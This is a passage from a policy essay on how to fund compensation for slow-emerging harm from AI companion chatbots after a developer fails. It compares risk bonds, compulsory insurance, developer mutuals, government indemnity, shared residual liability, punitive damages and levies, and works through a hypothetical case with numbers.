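Choosing what triggers payment is just as difficult. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources it shouldn't have, allows quick payment, but there is no comparable measure of a child's growing isolation. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who gets it. That could work for slow harm if a warning came early enough. In the example, someone would have had to find strong evidence of danger by 2032.

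A variant called the AI risk bond lets each developer define its own trigger, while independent auditors rate how well it manages risk. Suppose investors could safely earn r elsewhere and think they will lose everything with probability p. They then need a return R such that

(1 − p) × (1 + R) = 1 + r

With r at 4% and p at 2%, R is about 6.1%, and cautious investors will want more. Supporters expect investors to demand higher returns on bonds with weak triggers. That seems right for vague triggers, which make losses hard to predict, but wrong for narrow ones. Bondholders lose money when victims are paid, so they should accept a lower return on a bond that almost never pays victims. A regulator would therefore have to insist on a broad trigger. Even then, it would be hard in 2027 to define an injury that researchers first recognised in 2042.

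The bonds' one strength is that the full sum exists for as long as they last. Trout and colleagues point out that this also makes them expensive, and that they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors also know far less about AI risk than developers do, so somebody would still have to test the systems.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout prefers an insurance mandate for the few most advanced developers, with limits of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophic risks. The insurer would need a strong financial rating, and pure captive insurers would not qualify. He rejects a broader mandate that would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover and would let insurers write exclusions. Under that mandate, he expects insurers to exclude catastrophes if they can, and the largest companies to use captives.

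Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that some might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, which would cost developers more.

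Trout (2026) discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he finished the research before joining the AI insurer that employs him, and that the company did not fund it.

Trout's mandate would probably not help the victims in the example. Their injuries are costly enough to count as a catastrophe, but the mandate covers other kinds of danger, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, and breakdowns among large numbers of AI agents. If a legislature added slow injuries to the list, the victims would be helped only if it also required occurrence policies, and Trout's outline leaves that open.

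Trout explains why insurers struggle with slow harm. Claims arrive too late for the insurer to correct the premium, and a deductible has no effect once the policyholder has closed. An underwriter may also sell cover too cheaply and leave the losses to a successor. Trout accepts that long-delayed and diffuse harms will always be difficult for this kind of regulation.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) recommends compulsory insurance in place of auditors whom developers choose and pay. An auditor wins repeat business by being lenient, whereas an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a developer. Weil thinks Congress could add the requirement by amending the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which licensed auditors would check the largest developers.

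His policies would last a year and cover a developer's whole business. A major training run, a release of model weights or an unexpected capability would make the insurer reassess the risk. Annual policies suit a technology that changes every few months, but they suit slow-emerging harm only if they have occurrence terms. Without those terms, an insurer that left in 2028 would have had its capital at risk for only one year, even if the injury took fifteen years to come to light.

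*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federally backed reinsurance for extreme ones. The federal layer would be the most likely to still exist in 2042. But reinsurance repays an insurer for claims it has paid, so it would not help victims if the developer's policy had lapsed.

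### A mutual owned by developers

Developers could also insure one another without waiting for a mandate. Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund shared safety research. All three work for the same AI insurer.

Trout and colleagues think owners would take this seriously because each member's money is at risk from the others' mistakes, which gives members a reason to watch one another and share what they learn. Nuclear operators have a mutual of this kind, and shipowners' mutuals cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But there are thousands of shipowners, and a mutual for frontier developers might have only five or six members.

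One advantage of a mutual is that it could outlast the developer that failed in 2035. If the developer had held an occurrence policy, the mutual would still owe the victims money in 2042. But it might not have the money, because mutuals normally return surplus premiums to their members, and fourteen years with few or no claims could have persuaded the members that they had saved too much. The surviving members would also have a strong incentive to dispute the claims, since they would be paying for a failed competitor's mistakes. A law could require the mutual to hold reserves for decades and give independent directors control over late claims.

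### Government indemnity with risk-based fees

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a compulsory programme in which the government would cover developers' liability for disasters that private insurers could not cover. Developers would pay a risk-based fee to train a model with more than a set amount of computing. Government cover could suit slow-emerging harms because a government is more likely than any AI company to exist in 2042.

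To estimate that risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. In simplified form, an answer earns

log(actual share giving that answer ÷ share the experts predicted)

If 30% of experts call a disaster likely when the group had predicted that only 15% would, those 30% receive a positive score. In theory, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

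The method does not require checking answers against later events, which is useful when the harm takes fifteen years to appear, but it cannot reveal a danger that none of the experts has thought of. The government also chooses the questions, and in 2027 it would probably have asked about biological weapons before it asked about childhood companionship.

If it had asked the right question and the experts had put the chance of the $10 billion harm at 1%, the fair fee would have been 1% of $6.4 billion, or $64 million. If the government had collected that fee on each of 100 similar models and invested the money at 3%, it would have had $10 billion in 2042. That would cover the harm from the one model expected to cause it, but even if the risks were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance that two or more models did.

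But Trout would spend the fees on safety research and other AI programmes instead of saving them, with the government adding the most to research projects that attracted many contributors. This might prevent some harm, but taxpayers would pay the full $10 billion in 2042. Victims would probably be paid, as long as the programme covered slow injuries and let them claim after the developer had closed.

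### Making surviving developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier company caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the others would cover the remaining damages. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American state guarantee funds work in a similar way when an insurer fails.

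Suppose five other developers are still in business in 2042 and the formula gives them shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. They would owe $4 billion, $2.5 billion, $1.5 billion, $1.2 billion and $800 million, and nobody would have had to estimate the total in 2027.

The scheme depends on at least one firm surviving to pay. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, and if failures were independent, at least one of five rivals in 2027 would have a 95% chance of lasting until 2042. On average, though, only about two would last that long, and a lone survivor would owe the whole $10 billion. No money would be set aside before then, much as reactor owners pay certain charges only after a nuclear accident.

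Friedman mainly argues that companies would watch one another more closely if they might have to pay for one another's failures. They might agree on safety practices or form a mutual to share the cost. He accepts that a company could also become more reckless if its rivals would pay. His neatest answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has run out of money. He is less sure that this is wise for AI, because ruining a developer might disrupt useful safety work, and he considers charging rivals before a company fails. One of his safeguards in that case is to treat the rivals' payments as loans for the responsible company to repay, although this would not help once that company had closed.

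Which companies belong to the scheme matters more for slow harm than for a sudden disaster. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists membership among the questions the scheme's designers must settle, along with which events qualify. A company founded in 2039 could not have influenced a model from 2027, yet it might be one of the few able to pay. Excluding it would be fairer but would leave less for victims. Victims would also need a way to establish what a defunct company owed them, because its rivals' duty to pay depends on its liability.

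### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could also make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Weil proposes punitive damages when a developer's conduct causes harm and nearly causes a much larger harm, with the amount reflecting the risk of the larger one.

In the example, a family might sue in 2030 over an injury that the chatbot caused quickly. If the evidence showed a 1% chance of $10 billion in further harm, the court could add $100 million in punitive damages. The developer would pay while it still had money, so this approach addresses the cause of the judgment-proof problem better than a larger judgment in 2042 would. But it needs an early warning case, which some slow harms may not produce.

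In a 2024 paper, Trout objected that such punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that juries would have little basis for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. He added that developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to improve safety. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, note that limiting punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, but the group has not resolved its disagreement over them.

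Near-miss damages awarded in 2030 would normally go to the family that sued, not to victims in 2042, although some states take a share of punitive awards. A legislature could send part of the award to a trust for later victims. At 3% a year, $100 million paid into the trust in 2030 would grow to about $143 million by 2042, or about $1,430 for each of 100,000 victims.

### A levy on current AI use

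A government could wait until 2042 and then charge the AI companies active at the time, or their customers. If spending on AI were $500 billion a year, a 0.2% levy would raise $1 billion annually and pay for the whole harm in ten years. The government could borrow to pay victims sooner. Victims would not need to find a solvent defendant, and nobody would have to estimate the cost in advance.

The levy would give developers little reason to be careful in 2027, because a company that failed in 2035 would never pay it. Trout thinks national compensation funds that charge every company the same rate create the worst incentives of any form of insurance. His example is the American oil spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel. He considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

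A national fund might also exclude people injured abroad by the same model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* suggests that diffuse, slow harms are among those that private insurance handles least well, which supports some kind of public or shared fund. But the paper also raises two objections: rival governments are unlikely to agree readily on such a fund, and taxpayers may have no good reason to underwrite a private technology.

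### Who would have the money in 2042?

| Arrangement | Who holds money in 2042 | What releases it | Who set the amount | Can victims reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain escrow | A trustee | A court judgment or the trustee's decision | A regulator or the developer, in 2027 | Yes, if the trustee has not had to return it, but $500 million pays about 8% |
| Lapsed claims-made policy | Nobody | Nothing | The developer and its insurer | No |
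| Occurrence policy from 2027 | The 2027 insurer | Proof of injury in 2027 | The developer and its insurer, or a mandate | Yes, up to the limit, if someone can find the policy |
| Catastrophe bond or AI risk bond | Nobody, as investors recovered their money by 2032 | A trigger during the bond's term | The developer and investors | Only if an early warning moved the money into escrow |
| Trout's insurance mandate | A mutual or a group of insurers | A valid claim for a named catastrophe | The legislature | Probably not, because the list leaves out slow injuries |
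| Voluntary developers' mutual | The mutual, with its surviving members behind it | A claim under the failed member's policy | The members | Only with occurrence terms and reserves kept for decades |
| Government indemnity | The Treasury | A claim that the programme accepts | An agency, using experts' estimates for the fee | Yes, if the programme covers slow injury |
| Shared residual liability | The surviving developers | A finding of liability that the failed developer cannot pay | A court, in 2042 or later | Yes, if enough developers survive and can pay |
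| Near-miss punitive damages | Nobody, for these victims | Nothing | A court, before 2035 | No, unless part of the award went into a trust |
| Levy on current AI use | A public fund | Meeting the fund's rules | The government, after the harm appears | Yes, if they qualify |

The Treasury, the surviving developers and a levy could each plausibly provide most of the $10 billion, but all would raise it after the harm. Arrangements that collect money in advance would more likely provide a small part, unless a law made them much larger.

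### Would insurers make developers more careful?

Compulsory insurance might still be worth having if it prevented harm, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that it would. They expect insurers to have great difficulty telling careful AI developers from careless ones, and so to base premiums mainly on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products. Cyber insurers have sometimes reduced their losses through legal tactics that did nothing to stop attacks.

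Trout accepts that pricing will be hard but says insurers have other tools. They can refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic precaution, as cyber insurers did when they required customers to use two-factor authentication. A premium that rises with a company's size can also discourage the company from releasing products too widely or too soon, even if the premium does not reward better safety work. A mutual insurer could fill gaps in its knowledge by borrowing engineers from its members, and a government regulator would have the same gaps. Trout would combine insurance with strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal tactics.

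The research he cites is mixed. American drivers who let insurers monitor them became about 30% safer. Some studies of pollution insurance found that companies became more careless about small, frequent releases, while others found improvements for large accidents, including the fuel tank leaks in Michigan.

Trout's reply is fairly convincing for sudden catastrophes. Cyber insurers could sell small policies to thousands of customers and learn from the claims, but an insurer with $2 billion at risk on each of five developers would have too much at stake to learn that way. For slow harms, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case, because an insurer in 2027 would not know which precautions would protect a child's mental health at age thirty. It could learn this from claims only after the product had been off the market for years. Insurance for these harms might still compensate people, but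 legislators shouldn't count on it to make chatbots safer.

### What a mandate would cost

Putting $6.4 billion in escrow would be very wasteful if the harm had only a 1% chance of happening. A developer that could earn 8% by investing in its own business, while the trustee earned 3%, would give up about $320 million in returns in the first year. It would also have to put money in escrow for every similar model. Insurance ties up less capital because one reserve can cover many risks, although this advantage shrinks when all the models could fail in the same way.

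Weil thinks the industry can afford premiums, since it raises tens of billions of dollars for computing. He also argues that a developer that cannot afford to insure its work should slow down or do something else. That second argument is reasonable if the premium roughly matches the risk. But insurers charge extra for uncertainty, so a careful new company with no history might pay too much or find no cover. Shavell describes a similar problem for a chemical plant owner who could pay for the expected damage but not the worst case.

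Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy cover in proportion to their activity. This would be harder for companies that publish model weights, because they often earn nothing from the copies people run and cannot see how people use them. Weil would have the insurer reassess the risk when a company publishes weights, but the company can stop renewing its policy while the copies remain in use. A single payment into a trust at release would last longer than an annual policy, but even a modest sum could stop a university or a volunteer group from publishing a useful model.

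Another problem is that Trout's mandate would exempt small companies and apply only to a few of the most advanced developers, some of which may be among the likeliest to survive until 2042. Character.AI and most businesses that build companion apps on other companies' models would probably have been too small to be covered. A rule for slow injuries should depend more on how many people use a product, especially how many children, than on how much computing went into training it.

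Companies would also lobby for low amounts, as coal and oil producers have done successfully for decades. Trout considers a related worry, that insurers would lobby to restrict liability. He notes that claimants' lawyers lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. This is mildly reassuring about insurers, but it does not address lobbying by developers.

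Developers could reasonably argue for low amounts on the grounds that nobody sells enough cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity. The company also disclosed promises to cover other parties' losses without any cap. If a developer that had made such promises failed, the parties it had promised to cover would compete with injured users for its remaining assets.

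### Repairs drawn from older industries

The older cases suggest five changes that would improve almost any of these proposals, though some of the changes would help much more than others if a developer failed in 2035.

A ban on self-bonds and pure captives, which let a firm guarantee its own debts, would have prevented the worst losses on black lung benefits. A similar ban for AI developers would cost Google and Microsoft money for protection they may never need, and they would object. But, as with coal companies, cover for a financially strong firm should be fairly cheap. Relying on shared residual liability alone has the same weakness as self-guarantees, because surviving developers would be guaranteeing the industry's debts from their own assets.

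A trust outside the company would have kept the money from the developer's other creditors in 2035. The trust's closing date matters as much as its size. A trust that lasted 25 years, the European Union's longest deadline for claims over slow-emerging injuries, would still be open in 2042. Investors would dislike the wait, so the law could allow part of the money to be returned earlier if long-term studies of users found no harm.

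The developer could build up its trust while it had income, and the regulator could regularly recalculate the amount required. If the developer paid in $200 million at the start of each year from 2027 to 2034 and the trustee earned 3%, the trust would hold about $2.25 billion in 2042. The regulator could raise the payments as the number of users grew, and demand a recalculation before a large payout to shareholders. Early increases matter most because nobody could correct a shortfall after 2035.

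A regulator would still need a way to set the amount. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Trout's case studies offer some support. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents reasonably well because they knew which risk they were pricing, but they were unprepared for terrorism in 2001. If the exercise included a slow injury to millions of children, insurers would at least have to consider it, though their estimates could still be far too low, as the Manville trust's were.

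**Exposure records.** The public register suggested earlier would be cheap, and it should also list each model version and its dates of use. Sealed logs of users' conversations would cost more and could cause serious harm if stolen, so it might be better to keep only those of children and of users who agree. Keeping exposure records is the easiest of the five repairs to justify, because every arrangement that could pay in 2042 depends on evidence of exposure.

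**Levies on insurers or the industry.** A levy on AI use is more practical at first than one on AI insurers, which have too few customers. The levy should start before the harm appears and build a reserve, so that the fund does not depend on current sales the way West Virginia's mine fund depends on coal production. Companies that have already paid into a trust could pay a lower rate, preserving some reward for preparing early.

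These measures could work together. In the example, the trust would provide $2.25 billion and an occurrence policy another $2 billion, enough to pay each victim $42,500 immediately. A levy of $575 million a year for ten years could cover the remaining $5.75 billion. If the developer had instead failed in 2029, after three payments into the trust, the trust would have held only about $910 million in 2042, and the levy would have had to cover about $7.1 billion.
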